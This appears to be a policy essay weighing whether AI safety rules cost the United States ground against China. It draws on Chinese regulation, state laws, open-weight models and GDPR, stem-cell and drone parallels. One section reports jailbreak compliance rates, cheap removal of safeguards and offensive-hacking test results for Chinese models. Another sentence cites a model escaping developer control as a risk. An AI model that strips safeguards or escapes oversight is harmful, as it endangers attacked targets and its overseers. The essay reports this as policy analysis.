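China's crackdown on its technology companies is a harsher test of state intervention. In late 2020 the government stopped the public share offering of Ant Group, a financial technology company, at the last minute. It later fined Alibaba $2.8 billion for monopolistic practices and investigated the ride-hailing company Didi just after Didi listed its shares in the United States. State bodies took board seats at some firms. In a related campaign, the government nearly destroyed the private tutoring industry, then worth tens of billions of dollars.

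China's leaders thought the country's technology could withstand the crackdown. Chinese companies dominated the world market for facial recognition, and China published more AI research than any other country. Then ChatGPT's release showed that China had fallen behind in language models, the kind of AI that turned out to matter most. The crackdown is one possible explanation for this lag.

The AI rules of the period are unlikely to have slowed Chinese AI. The algorithm rule took effect only eight months before ChatGPT appeared, the deepfake rule came after it, and neither restricted the training of language models. The wider campaign could have done more harm by frightening investors and making companies like Alibaba less willing to take on risky projects. Singer and Sheehan describe the campaign in detail but don't estimate its effect on AI, which would be hard to separate from other events.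 China was under pandemic lockdowns for much of that time, Chinese companies had put much of their effort into facial recognition and surveillance, and OpenAI had surprised its American competitors too.

Unpredictable government may have a lasting effect on investment in AI. Venture capital funding for Chinese AI start-ups fell by almost half in the first quarter of 2025 compared with a year earlier, even though DeepSeek had just impressed the world. Singer and Sheehan attribute the fall to slow growth, geopolitical uncertainty and regulatory scrutiny, but don't say how much each contributed. American limits on investing in China also reduced funding. If scrutiny accounts for even part of the fall, investors' fear of what the government might do next could hurt Chinese developers more than the tests they have to pass.

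That possibility complicates Sheehan's praise for the "small, fast, flexible" approach. Regulators who can revise a rule quickly can correct a mistake, as China's did between April and July 2023, but they can also tighten the rule when the political mood changes. Chinese companies have seen both. Sacks fears the same kind of discretion in the United States, where he thinks a later administration would abuse an optional review. Sheehan wants the United States to develop the long practical experience with the technology that Chinese regulators have, but not to copy Beijing otherwise. He sees a start in the voluntary tests that the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already runs.

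China requires companies to get approval before they launch a chatbot, and Chinese models still compete with the best in the world. This refutes the claim that any serious regulation makes a country fall behind its rivals. It doesn't prove that the approval process had no effect on the pace of development, and it can't show what would happen if a government limited training or research, because China has not tried that.

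## Do domestic rules leave foreign developers unbound?

Chinese developers have customers in other countries, whose laws can apply to them. The case against unilateral rules rests on the assumption that an American rule binds only American companies. That assumption is weaker if the rule covers models sold in the United States than if it covers only companies based there.

A cap on the computing power that American companies may use for training would apply only to those companies. A Chinese company would be free of it even if all its customers were American. Car safety standards apply to the product, so a Japanese carmaker has to meet American standards to sell in America. If an AI rule worked the same way, a Chinese developer would have to comply or give up the American market. Legislators can apply disclosure and testing duties to either the developer or the product. Limits on development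 nearly always apply to the developer, because a government can inspect data centres only on its own territory.

### What the laws cover

California's SB 53 covers companies that "trained or initiated the training" of a frontier model, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) found nothing in it about activity within California, so on paper it covers Chinese companies as well as American ones. New York's RAISE Act explicitly applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. A Chinese chatbot with users in Manhattan would meet that requirement.

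The size thresholds then exempt many Chinese developers from most of the two states' duties, which begin at $500 million in revenue. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, puts Z.ai's 2025 revenue far below that, at $105 million. That revenue has doubled every year since 2022, and at the same rate it would pass the threshold in 2028.

Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance earn far more than $500 million, but a developer must also have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token (a piece of a word) of training data. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, so reaching the threshold would take about 52 trillion tokens. It would take several times more tokens if the model uses only some of its parameters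 at once, as many recent models do.

New York's law originally also covered models distilled from a frontier model at a computing cost of over $5 million, so it might have applied to Chinese developers who copy American models. The amended definition, which the insurance publisher IRMI quotes, is based on computing power, like California's.

The European Union's AI Act applies more widely. It covers any company that places a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is established and whatever its revenue. Its computing threshold for extra duties is a tenth of the American one. The European Commission can fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to withdraw a model.

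Rules are harder to enforce against foreign developers. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, but a Chinese developer with no staff or money in the United States could ignore the penalty, because a Chinese court is very unlikely to enforce it. Regulators have more power over app stores and other companies through which a developer reaches its users. In January 2025 Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data, after the company said that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. DeepSeek's app disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores that week, although its open weights stayed online. South Korea's regulator suspended new downloads the next month, and the app returned in April after DeepSeek revised its privacy policy. Both cases concerned privacy, but they suggest that a Chinese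 company will change its conduct to operate in a market it wants.

There is little sign so far that American disclosure rules have influenced foreign developers. SB 53 requires reports by launch, but developers had published safety results by launch for only nine of the 857 Chinese models that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed, according to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026). Many of the 857 models predate the law or were too small for it to cover.

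### At home, abroad and in the military

Chinese models are losing access to American government work. Texas, New York and Virginia restricted DeepSeek early in 2025, according to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025). That December, Congress barred the Pentagon and its contractors from using Chinese, Russian, Iranian or North Korean AI but allowed case-by-case waivers, as WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025) explains.

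In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security announced an order requiring civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and stop buying them. The department cited data protection and the risk of malware, according to Woollacott's *US bans DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* (2026). *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the order also covers other companies' products built on DeepSeek but exempts national security systems. A bill to keep all models from "foreign adversary" countries off federal systems had not passed, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026).

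Private American companies can still use Chinese models. In mid-October, *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026) found no general ban and no new trade sanctions over distillation. Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is on the Commerce Department's Entity List, which restricts American exports to it, but Americans can still download its models. In November, a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee examined the adoption of Chinese open-weight models by Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Its recommendations include barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, according to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026).

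An American developer competing for Airbnb's business therefore has to follow SB 53, while its Chinese rival may fall below the thresholds or ignore the law. In such cases, domestic rules mostly do leave foreign developers unbound in practice. But the House Homeland Security Committee attributes the Chinese models' success to low prices, easy customisation and near-frontier performance. A compliance cost of a fraction of 1 per cent explains very little of that success. Legislators could also make the terms more equal by placing duties on whoever offers a model to the public, including an American cloud company that hosts Chinese weights.

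American safety law doesn't protect American developers in third countries such as Brazil or Indonesia, where they compete with Chinese developers that haven't paid to comply with it. But the cost of publishing a framework or testing a model doesn't rise with each foreign sale, so it should rarely decide a contract. Restrictions on who may use a model are more damaging. After the June 2026 order that cut foreigners off from Claude Fable and Mythos, *US AI restrictions could give Chinese competitors an edge* (Kitson, 2026) relayed a CNBC report that such measures could help Chinese companies. A foreign business that lost its AI for 19 days has a good reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, because no government can switch it off. Access to Chinese models is not entirely dependable either. The House report notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate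 terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

Market rules do not apply to China's armed forces. According to Anthropic, the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models to coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. A Californian disclosure law will not affect those purchases, and Europe's AI Act exempts military systems even within the EU. But a rule about public release need not hold back the American military, which can receive a model before the public does. A rule weakens the American military's position relative to China's only if it slows development, because the Pentagon's suppliers then have less to offer.

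### The open-weight objection

Foreign open-weight models are a bigger problem for defenders of regulation. Once someone runs one privately, the developer can't see the requests or close the user's account. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam 2026) argues that controls can then work only at a few chokepoints. Users can also remove the model's safeguards, which takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing, according to the House report. If an American law makes Claude refuse to write attack code, a criminal can use a Chinese model instead. American developers then pay for safeguards that inconvenience their honest customers without preventing the attack.

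South Korea may have experienced this problem. Several of its largest banks and other financial institutions suffered breaches within days of each other in September and October 2026. The House report cites public accounts that the attacker used a Chinese open-source hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Stricter rules for American developers would not have applied to that tool.

In 2025 CAISI tested how Chinese and American models responded to openly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, a technique for getting around safeguards. DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 per cent of the requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency.

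Newer Chinese models have done better on some tests. In July 2026 CAISI found that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even with a jailbreak. But it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working attacks but had no openly malicious purpose. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones. Moonshot's Kimi K3 also attempted offensive hacking tasks, and its safeguards did not stop it, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

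These refusal rates understate the danger, because a determined user can remove an open-weight model's safeguards altogether. The model's capabilities without them matter more, and in these the Chinese models trailed the American ones. In the same assessment, Kimi K3 never gained full control of a target in 41 tests of attack development, while the strongest American models averaged 20 successes. In a simulated attack on a company network, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, though the network had no active defenders.

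Defenders of regulation can therefore reply that the most capable models are still the main danger, and most of those are American and closed. A criminal who can't get help from one of them has to use a weaker model. The availability of free Chinese models also has no bearing on some harms, such as an American model escaping its developer's control. SB 53 requires large developers to assess catastrophic risks from their own internal use of models, as the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) notes.

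The gap also gives software developers time to fix security flaws. With early access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of the Firefox browser fixed more flaws in one month than in all of 2025, according to Anthropic. A later open-weight model could not exploit those flaws in an updated browser. UK AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, estimated that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025.

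That trend weakens the reply. In September an American developer reported that Z.ai's newest model could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. The House report concludes that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in cybersecurity. Five months isn't much less than six, and American models have since improved. But anyone could download Z.ai's model, while OpenAI and Anthropic still make organisations register for their strongest hacking models. Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks of safety testing, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), but that delay gave defenders little extra time.

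CNAS (2026) argues for judging Chinese systems by what they can do as well as by how far behind they are. Even if the lag stays constant, they will eventually gain every dangerous ability that the leading systems have. How much that matters depends on how well people can prepare during the lag. Programmers can patch a browser in weeks, but a country needs far longer to prepare for a new pathogen.

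The objection is strongest against a rule that would stop American companies from releasing open-weight models no more capable than those already available from China. Such a rule would prevent very little harm and would leave more of the open-weight market to Chinese developers. The objection is weakest against rules for closed models that are much more capable than any model people can download. It would also be weaker if Chinese companies stopped publishing the weights of their best models, and Anthropic thought in May that they were moving in that direction.

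### Do other countries copy the rules?

A rule stops being unilateral once the rival's government adopts it too or the rival's companies follow it voluntarily. The legal scholar Anu Bradford calls the worldwide spread of European standards the "Brussels effect". This can happen because other governments pass similar laws, or because companies find it easier to apply the strictest large market's rules everywhere than to run two versions of a product.

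Some governments have copied others' AI rules since the EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. South Korea passed a broad AI law that December, with special duties for high-impact uses and a requirement that some foreign companies appoint a local representative. The clearest case is in the United States, where New York's governor negotiated changes to the RAISE Act to match California's law, describing the result as "a unified benchmark among the country's leading tech states", according to the law firm Jones Walker. Illinois followed in 2026. But these states regulate the same handful of companies and are not foreign rivals, so their example is weak evidence about what Washington and Beijing will do. The federal government has not adopted California's rules, and China's rules grew largely out of its own worries about information control.

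Companies have accepted European rules selectively. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models in 2025. Anthropic's watermark shows that European law can also change the product. Meta refused to sign the code, and the first list of signatories included no Chinese developer. In 2024, Meta had also withheld some models that handle images from Europe, citing unpredictable regulation, but released them elsewhere.

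How much domestic rules affect foreign developers probably depends largely on the kind of rule. A company can use one safety framework in every country at almost no extra cost, but it can run a filter in Paris and switch it off in Jakarta. A cap on training is the least likely to spread by itself, because a foreign company that ignored it would gain an advantage over those that obeyed.

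## Did regulating first cost other countries their lead?

Researchers can still only forecast how an American AI law would affect the race with China, but economists have measured some of the results when other governments regulated a technology before their rivals did. Opponents of AI rules point most often to Europe. In early 2025, Vice President JD Vance warned the European Union that its far-reaching digital regulations had made it "late to the race" in AI, according to The Regulatory Review's *Do Digital Regulations Hinder Innovation?* (2025).

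### Europe's privacy law

Most of the measurements concern the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which the EU adopted in April 2016 and began to enforce on 25 May 2018. It requires companies to secure personal data, keep records of how they use it, report breaches, and correct or delete data on request. Fines can reach 4 per cent of worldwide revenue. The law covers more than 20 million firms, so it is only a rough guide to the effects of rules for a handful of AI developers, but researchers have studied it far more closely than any AI law.

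Jia, Jin and Wagman (2018), in *The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment*, compared investment in young technology companies in the EU and the United States. They used a method called difference-in-differences:

*effect* = (EU after − EU before) − (US after − US before)

Anything that changed investment equally in both places cancels out. By this measure, the first four months of GDPR enforcement reduced the number of deals in Europe by 17.6 per cent and the money raised in the average deal by 39.6 per cent. The finished study used data from 2014 to April 2019 and found a 26.1 per cent drop in monthly deals, according to INFORMS's *GDPR Has Dampened Investment in European Tech Ventures, Study Finds* (2021). The drop was about 31 per cent for ventures that relied heavily on data. The effect was largest in the first six months.

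The relative loss of 26 per cent could reflect American growth rather than a fall in European investment. If the number of European deals stayed flat while the American number grew by 35 per cent, the gap would be about the same, and 2018 was a boom year for American venture capital. But comparing Europe with the rest of the world gave similar results, so an American boom is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

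A follow-up study, *How Does Privacy Regulation Affect Transatlantic Venture Investment?* (Jin, Leccese and colleagues, 2025), also compared industries that depend on personal data with industries that don't, so that an unrelated slump among European technology companies would cancel out too. It found a 19.2 per cent relative decline in funding rounds that had American investors but no European ones. American investors also became less likely to lead a round or to invest alone. The privacy law therefore probably did drive some investors away. Both studies use data that end in 2019, so they can't show whether the money came back later.

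Janßen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, reported a larger loss. They followed 4.1 million apps on Google's app store from 2016 to 2019 and concluded that the GDPR had driven out about a third of the apps on offer and cut the number of new ones by 47.2 per cent. The number of new apps that went on to reach 10,000 or 100,000 installations fell almost as steeply as the total, so the loss was not limited to apps that few people would have used.

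The study's weakness is its lack of a comparison group. The GDPR applies to any app with European users, wherever the developer is, and Janßen and colleagues acknowledged that they had trouble finding apps it did not affect. A response from the University of Oxford (2022) offers a different explanation for the missing apps. In 2018 Google began its first big removal of outdated apps since opening its store ten years earlier. More than 116,000 apps disappeared on a single day in late March, almost two months before the GDPR took effect. Apple had always removed old apps, and its store had no sudden drop. It lost about 8 per cent of its apps in the period before the law and 10 per cent in the quarters after it. Europe also brought in less than 18 per cent of the Google store's revenue, so it seems unlikely that a European law would have eliminated a third of the world's apps.

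The Oxford response is persuasive about the size of the effect, but some apps did disappear because of the law. Janßen and colleagues surveyed 650 German developers, and one in seven said they had withdrawn an app because of the new requirements and costs. One in eleven had developed an app but decided not to launch it. A developer with 20 apps may have withdrawn only one, so these answers are consistent with a loss much smaller than a third.

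The best evidence on costs comes from *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024), which uses seven years of records from a large cloud-computing provider, covering tens of thousands of firms. Two years after enforcement of the GDPR began, European firms were storing 26 per cent less data than comparable American firms and using 15 per cent less computing. The paper estimates that data would have to become 22 per cent more expensive, on average, to make firms cut back that far.

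Firms spend more than three times as much on computing as on data, so the combined cost of the two rose by only 3.9 per cent. Both are a small part of what most firms spend.

| Industry | Rise in the cost of data | Rise in variable production costs |
|---|---|---|
| Software | 28.1% | 0.62% |
| Services | 20.3% | 0.16% |
| Manufacturing | 15.3% | 0.08% |

These small percentages add up to €18.1 billion a year across the industries in the study. The figures leave out multinational companies and any inventions that firms never made because of the law. Costs rose less for larger firms than for small ones.

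Mario Draghi, a former head of the European Central Bank, cited a very similar figure in a speech, *Mario Draghi in Brussels* (2025), as evidence that privacy law slows European AI. He said that the GDPR had raised the cost of data by about 20 per cent, but did not mention how little this adds to a typical firm's costs. The averages in the table may still understate the cost to a European company that builds AI models, because these companies train their models on huge amounts of text from the web, and Demirer and colleagues found that firms can't easily make up for missing data with more computing.

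### The AI Act

Europeans have had to wait for several AI products. Google opened its Bard chatbot to 180 countries and territories in May 2023 but left out the EU, where it released Bard two months later, after Ireland's data protection authority raised concerns. Meta postponed its AI assistant in Europe in June 2024, when the same authority objected to the company's plan to train on users' posts, and launched a limited version the following March. Apple brought its AI features to European iPhones in April 2025, about five months after their American release, and blamed the delay on the EU's competition law for large digital platforms.

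None of these delays is good evidence about the AI Act. The companies were responding to privacy and competition law, and the Act's duties on general-purpose models did not apply until August 2025. Apple was also fighting the competition law at the time, so it had a reason to make the law look harmful. Delays like these hurt European customers and the firms that would have built on the products, but they do little to change which country builds the best models.

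Draghi is a critic of European regulation, but he said in his speech that the AI Act's first rules, including its ban on some uses of AI, had "landed without major complications". He was worried instead about the rules for "high-risk" systems in areas such as critical infrastructure and health, and he wanted the EU to pause them until it understood their drawbacks better. In July 2025 the heads of 40 European technology companies, including the chip-equipment maker ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, had asked for a two-year delay, as PYMNTS reported.

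The EU gave them much of what they wanted. According to the National Law Review, the Digital Omnibus amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the main high-risk duties from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products from August 2027 to August 2028. No company has had to comply with these duties yet, so nobody can measure their cost. The postponement suggests that European governments expected the cost to be substantial, much as Beijing did when it softened its draft rules in 2023. But the high-risk duties fall mainly on companies that build or use AI for particular purposes. The Act's duties on general-purpose models are closer to California's law, and had already applied for almost a year when the EU made this change.

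### Why Europe lags

Europe is behind the United States and China in AI. By Draghi's count, the United States produced 40 large foundation models in 2024, China 15 and the EU three. His earlier report for the European Commission, *The Future of European Competitiveness* (2024), notes that American companies attract 61 per cent of global funding for AI start-ups and European companies 6 per cent.

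The report puts some of the blame on regulation. It counts about 100 EU laws aimed at technology and more than 270 regulators active in digital networks. It argues that only large companies, which are often foreign, can afford to comply with so many rules, so laws meant to restrain large American companies may protect them from European challengers. The report also criticises the computing threshold that triggers extra duties under the AI Act. Some leading models had already passed that threshold.

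In *The False Choice Between Digital Regulation and Innovation*, Bradford (2024) rejects regulation as the main explanation and points to four other differences. A European start-up has to expand across many countries with different languages, tax systems and consumer laws, while an American one begins with a huge home market. Venture capital is scarcer in Europe, especially for companies that need large sums to grow. European bankruptcy laws punish failure more harshly, which discourages founders from taking risks. And the United States has been much better at attracting talent from abroad.

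Bradford's best evidence is that Europe had failed to produce a company comparable to Google or Facebook well before it had strict digital laws. Google was founded in 1998 and Facebook in 2004, when Europe regulated the internet lightly. The EU's rules on platforms' liability for what users post were much like American ones, and its privacy law was weaker than the GDPR. The European Commission didn't open its first antitrust investigation of Google until 2010. Draghi's report adds that nobody in the EU has built a company from scratch in the past 50 years that is now worth more than €100 billion. For most of that time, the EU had little digital regulation.

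The AI Act is even less likely to have caused the gap. It became law in August 2024, almost two years after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Investors might have held back earlier, since the Commission had proposed the Act in 2021. But the GDPR had much smaller effects in the two years between its adoption and its enforcement than it did afterwards, according to *The Short-Run Effects of the General Data Protection Regulation*, the published version of the venture capital study. If investors treated the AI Act the same way, anticipation can explain only a small part of the gap.

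Bradford's argument has weak points. She concedes that it is hard to measure how much each of her four factors contributes, so she can't show that regulation contributes little. She also quotes a legal scholar, Tal Zarsky, who thinks that Facebook, Gmail and Amazon might not have emerged if Europe's 1995 privacy directive had been strictly applied worldwide. On that view, Europe was stricter than the United States even in the 1990s. And two of her four factors, bankruptcy law and differing national rules, are forms of regulation.

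She and Draghi disagree less than their conclusions suggest. His report also describes the fragmented market as a central problem, and argues that it partly explains the shortage of venture capital, because companies with poor growth prospects have less use for investors' money. In his speech he also cited energy prices. European industry pays more than twice as much for electricity as its American competitors, and power makes up as much as 40 per cent of a data centre's running costs. *Draghi disappoints on digital* (2024), from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, likewise lists compliance costs as one of several causes.

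Regulation most likely made an existing European weakness somewhat worse. It didn't cost Europe a lead in AI, because Europe didn't have one. Europe probably came closest with DeepMind, the London laboratory that Google bought in 2014, while Britain was still in the EU, and American money had much more to do with that sale than European law did.

Europe's experience does show the United States the risk of inconsistent laws. Bradford points out that without the GDPR, companies would have faced 27 national privacy laws, and Draghi complains that national governments have added their own requirements to it anyway. Fifty different state AI laws could cost American developers more than a single federal law of the same strictness. The states have mostly avoided this so far, and New York rewrote its law to match California's.

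### Stem cells

American stem cell research is a closer parallel, because a leading country restricted itself. Embryonic stem cells can develop into any type of cell in the body. In 1998 a University of Wisconsin team led by James Thomson became the first to isolate human ones, using a method that destroys the embryo. In August 2001 President George W. Bush limited federal funding to research on cell lines that already existed. He did so for ethical reasons rather than safety, and scientists could still use private or state money. But the limit applied only to Americans, while Britain, Israel, Singapore and other countries continued to fund the field.

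*An International Gap in Human ES Cell Research* (Jason Owen-Smith and Jennifer McCormick, 2006) counted each country's papers. The American share fell from about a third in 2002 to about a quarter in 2004. The country that starts a field usually loses share as others enter it, whatever its government does, so the fall doesn't by itself show that policy cost the United States its lead.

In *Growing Stem Cells* (2012), Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern compared stem cell research with work on RNA interference, a way of switching off genes. Both fields grew out of discoveries made in the late 1990s, but only stem cell research faced funding limits. If the American share had fallen only because the rest of the world was catching up, it should have fallen similarly in both fields. Instead, American stem cell research dropped 35 to 40 per cent below the expected level.

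Most of the shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. American research then recovered, years before President Barack Obama lifted the limits in 2009. Scientists at elite universities and those with foreign partners led the recovery. They could find other money, and in 2004 California's voters approved $3 billion for the field. Scientists at less wealthy institutions had fewer ways around the policy.

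A shortfall of that size over two years equals eight to ten months of lost research. A similar loss in AI could erase the American lead of six to nine months. Published papers are an imperfect measure of who is ahead, though, and the government withdrew the field's main source of funds, which no disclosure law does. A limit on development, such as a legal cap on training compute, could be worse in one respect, because a developer that reached the cap could not lawfully continue at home, while American biologists could still work with private money.

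### Drones

In the early 2010s, American rules kept most businesses from flying drones, while a Chinese company, DJI, took over the world market for small civilian drones. From 2007, the Federal Aviation Administration barred commercial flights without its permission. It began to grant exemptions in 2014 and introduced a general rule in August 2016. DJI released its first Phantom, a ready-to-fly drone, in 2013, and by most estimates had well over half the market by 2016.

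The theory that regulation handed the drone industry to China doesn't fit the rules well, though it fits the timing. The FAA regulated flights, not manufacturers, so an American farmer needed the same permission to survey a field with a Chinese drone as with an American one. Hobbyists, who bought most of the early drones, didn't need permission at all. Flying was restricted in China too, since its military controlled most of the airspace.

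Manufacturing explains more of DJI's lead than flight rules do. DJI, based in Shenzhen, could get motors, batteries, sensors and cameras from nearby factories that also supplied the smartphone industry. It designed most of the important parts itself, brought out new models quickly and cut prices sharply. Its main American competitor, 3D Robotics of California, relied on a contract manufacturer and on GoPro's cameras. The company's Solo drone, released in 2015, had trouble with satellite positioning, and its camera stabiliser arrived late. Forbes reported that 3D Robotics had spent almost $100 million by the time it gave up on consumer drones in 2016. Looser flight rules would not have fixed the Solo's faults or enabled the company to match DJI's prices.

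The rules probably did more harm to commercial uses of drones. Amazon told Congress in 2015 that it had already moved on to a newer design by the time the FAA approved one of its delivery drones for testing. It tested in Canada and Britain instead. Zipline, a Californian company, began delivering blood by drone in Rwanda in 2016 and only later built up its American business. Both companies kept developing the technology, but Americans got the service later. This evidence comes from company histories and the order of events, so it is much weaker than the stem cell study, which had a comparison group.

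### Pollution rules

Countries have tightened their pollution laws at different times for half a century, which gives economists many more cases to compare. In *The Impacts of Environmental Regulations on Competitiveness*, Antoine Dechezleprêtre and Misato Sato (2017) reviewed the research and concluded that a country that moves first can suffer small but measurable losses of trade, jobs, factories and productivity in the short run, mostly in industries that pollute heavily or use a lot of energy. Transport costs, nearby customers and the quality of local workers affect where companies invest much more than these laws do.

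Regulation has caused sizeable losses in some industries. *The Effects of Environmental Regulation on the Competitiveness of U.S. Manufacturing* (Michael Greenstone, John List and Chad Syverson, 2012) estimates that polluting plants became 4.8 per cent less productive in American counties that faced stricter rules because they had failed federal air-quality standards. Opponents of AI regulation could fairly cite this, along with the rising cost of nuclear plants. The loss to the country as a whole is smaller, because some production moved to places with looser rules, many of them other American counties.

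Later research on Europe's carbon market found less harm. Since 2005 the EU has required power stations and large factories to hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. In *The Joint Impact of the European Union Emissions Trading System on Carbon Emissions and Economic Performance*, Dechezleprêtre, Daniel Nachtigall and Frank Venmans (2023) compared regulated companies with similar unregulated ones. They found that the system cut emissions by about 10 per cent between 2005 and 2012, with no significant fall in profits or employment. But governments gave away most of the permits in those years and the price was often low, so a stricter system might have done more harm.

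Some defenders of regulation argue that strict rules can even make a country more competitive, an idea the business scholar Michael Porter proposed in the 1990s. As Bradford explains the idea, a demanding rule forces companies to redesign their products, and the first to succeed gain an advantage that can be worth more than the cost of complying.

The evidence supports only part of this. In *Environmental Policy and Directed Technological Change*, Raphael Calel and Dechezleprêtre (2016) found that the carbon market increased low-carbon patents among regulated companies by as much as 10 per cent, so regulation can lead companies to invent. But Dechezleprêtre and Sato concluded that the benefits to regulated companies don't appear to cover their costs. In *The Impact of Environmental Regulation on Firm and Country Competitiveness*, Mark Cohen and Adeline Tubb (2018) combined the results of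 103 studies. The estimates most often showed no clear effect in either direction, and gains were more likely for regions or countries than for individual companies.

An AI safety law might have a similar effect, for example by creating demand for cheaper tests and more precise filters. American companies would then be the first to sell them. That would help the United States compete only if foreign customers wanted these products or their governments later adopted similar rules.

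### When the losses were large

The largest well-supported losses in these cases came when a rule cut off something innovators needed and could not quickly replace. Bush's policy took away federal grants, and the GDPR made investors wary of young companies that depended on personal data. Rules that only added to a company's costs usually caused small losses, because those costs were a small share of total spending. Heavily polluting factories were the exception, since they had to change how they made their products.

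Size also mattered. The GDPR raised costs least for large firms, and American stem cell research recovered first at elite universities. The GDPR's effect on the American technology giants is probably the closest match to a safety rule for a few very rich developers. Bradford quotes Google as saying that it had spent "hundreds of years of human time" on compliance. Even 500 years of work at $300,000 a year would cost $150 million, or about 0.1 per cent of the 2018 revenue of Google's parent company. That percentage is close to Scott Alexander's estimate of the cost of safety testing as a share of the cost of training a model. The giants remained far ahead of their European rivals, and the law may even have strengthened their position.

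The comparison is flawed because the GDPR applied to everyone who served European customers, so Google's competitors in Europe had to comply too. American companies would be at a disadvantage to Chinese developers that ignored an American law, but the disadvantage would be small if complying cost around a thousandth of revenue.

Limits on AI development are more like the stem cell policy, while rules on AI users are more like the FAA's flight rules, which delayed services at home more than they weakened American technology. It is reassuring that the United States recovered from the stem cell policy within a few years, but it could do so partly because other countries did not use their advantage to pull further ahead. Recursive self-improvement could let a leading AI developer pull further ahead, which would make the lost ground much harder to recover.

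## Do safety rules speed up or slow down the use of AI?

A country gains little from the world's best AI model if its firms, schools and hospitals don't use it. Suppose an American model saves each worker who uses it 10 per cent of the working day, and a third of workers use it. The United States then saves 3.3 per cent of its working time. If a rival's weaker model saves 8 per cent but half the workforce uses it, the rival saves 4 per cent.

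Germany led the world in chemistry in the late nineteenth century, but the United States became the strongest industrial economy. In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that this was because America had more engineers who could spread machine tools and standard parts through its industries. If he is right, a safety rule's effect on the people who use AI could matter more than its effect on the laboratories that build it.

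### China's bet on applications

Scott Alexander expects China to compete hardest in using AI in products, firms and public services, rather than in building general models. On Astral Codex Ten, he describes a strategy in which China accepts models one or two years behind America's for the decade it might take to catch up in chips, while putting its models to work faster in robots, drones and factories. China is already better than America at most advanced manufacturing, and its government can override objections about lost jobs.

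Rohit Krishnan isn't convinced that China will settle for this. He points out on Strange Loop Canon that DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has said he believes in superintelligence, and that the Communist Party can redirect money very quickly when it sees an opportunity.

China's AI+ plan, published in August 2025, set a target of 90 per cent AI adoption across large parts of the economy by 2030. Singer (2025), in *China Wants to Integrate AI Into 90 Percent of Its Economy*, predicted that the plan would fail for lack of money. Venture capital for Chinese AI start-ups had fallen to $4.7 billion in the second quarter of that year, the lowest in a decade. AI also takes longer to install than the payment and delivery apps that China spread successfully in the 2010s. A hospital, for example, may need years to fit a model into its work.

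Investment has since recovered. Investors put about 250 billion yuan (roughly $35 billion) into Chinese AI in the first half of 2026, 82 per cent more than in all of 2025, according to *我国生成式人工智能用户规模突破7亿人* (郑, 2026), a Chinese summary of an official report. That removes much of Singer's reason for pessimism, although the total doesn't separate applications from models and chips. According to the same report, AI use among China's larger manufacturers is over 30 per cent, and the country is expected to make more than 100,000 humanoid robots this year. More than 700 million people, about half the population, had used generative AI by the end of June, according to Xinhua's *Generative AI users in China exceed 700 million* (2026).

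It is hard to tell whether the United States or China uses AI more. Microsoft estimated that 26.3 per cent of working-age Americans and 15.4 per cent of working-age Chinese used it, according to THE Journal's *AI Adoption Surging, while Infrastructure and Language Gaps Persist* (2026). But the estimate relies partly on data from Windows computers, and Our World in Data's *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) warns that it covers parts of China poorly. China Innovation Watch concludes that China is behind by comparing its official figure for the end of 2025, 42.8 per cent of the whole population, with an American survey's 54.6 per cent of working-age adults. If both figures covered the same age group, the gap would be smaller and might not exist.

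None of these figures measures how much work AI does. Three quarters of Chinese users ask it questions, and only 10.8 per cent use it to write code. A country could have hundreds of millions of such users and still lag in using AI in factories and hospitals, the uses Alexander worries about.

### Trust and reliability

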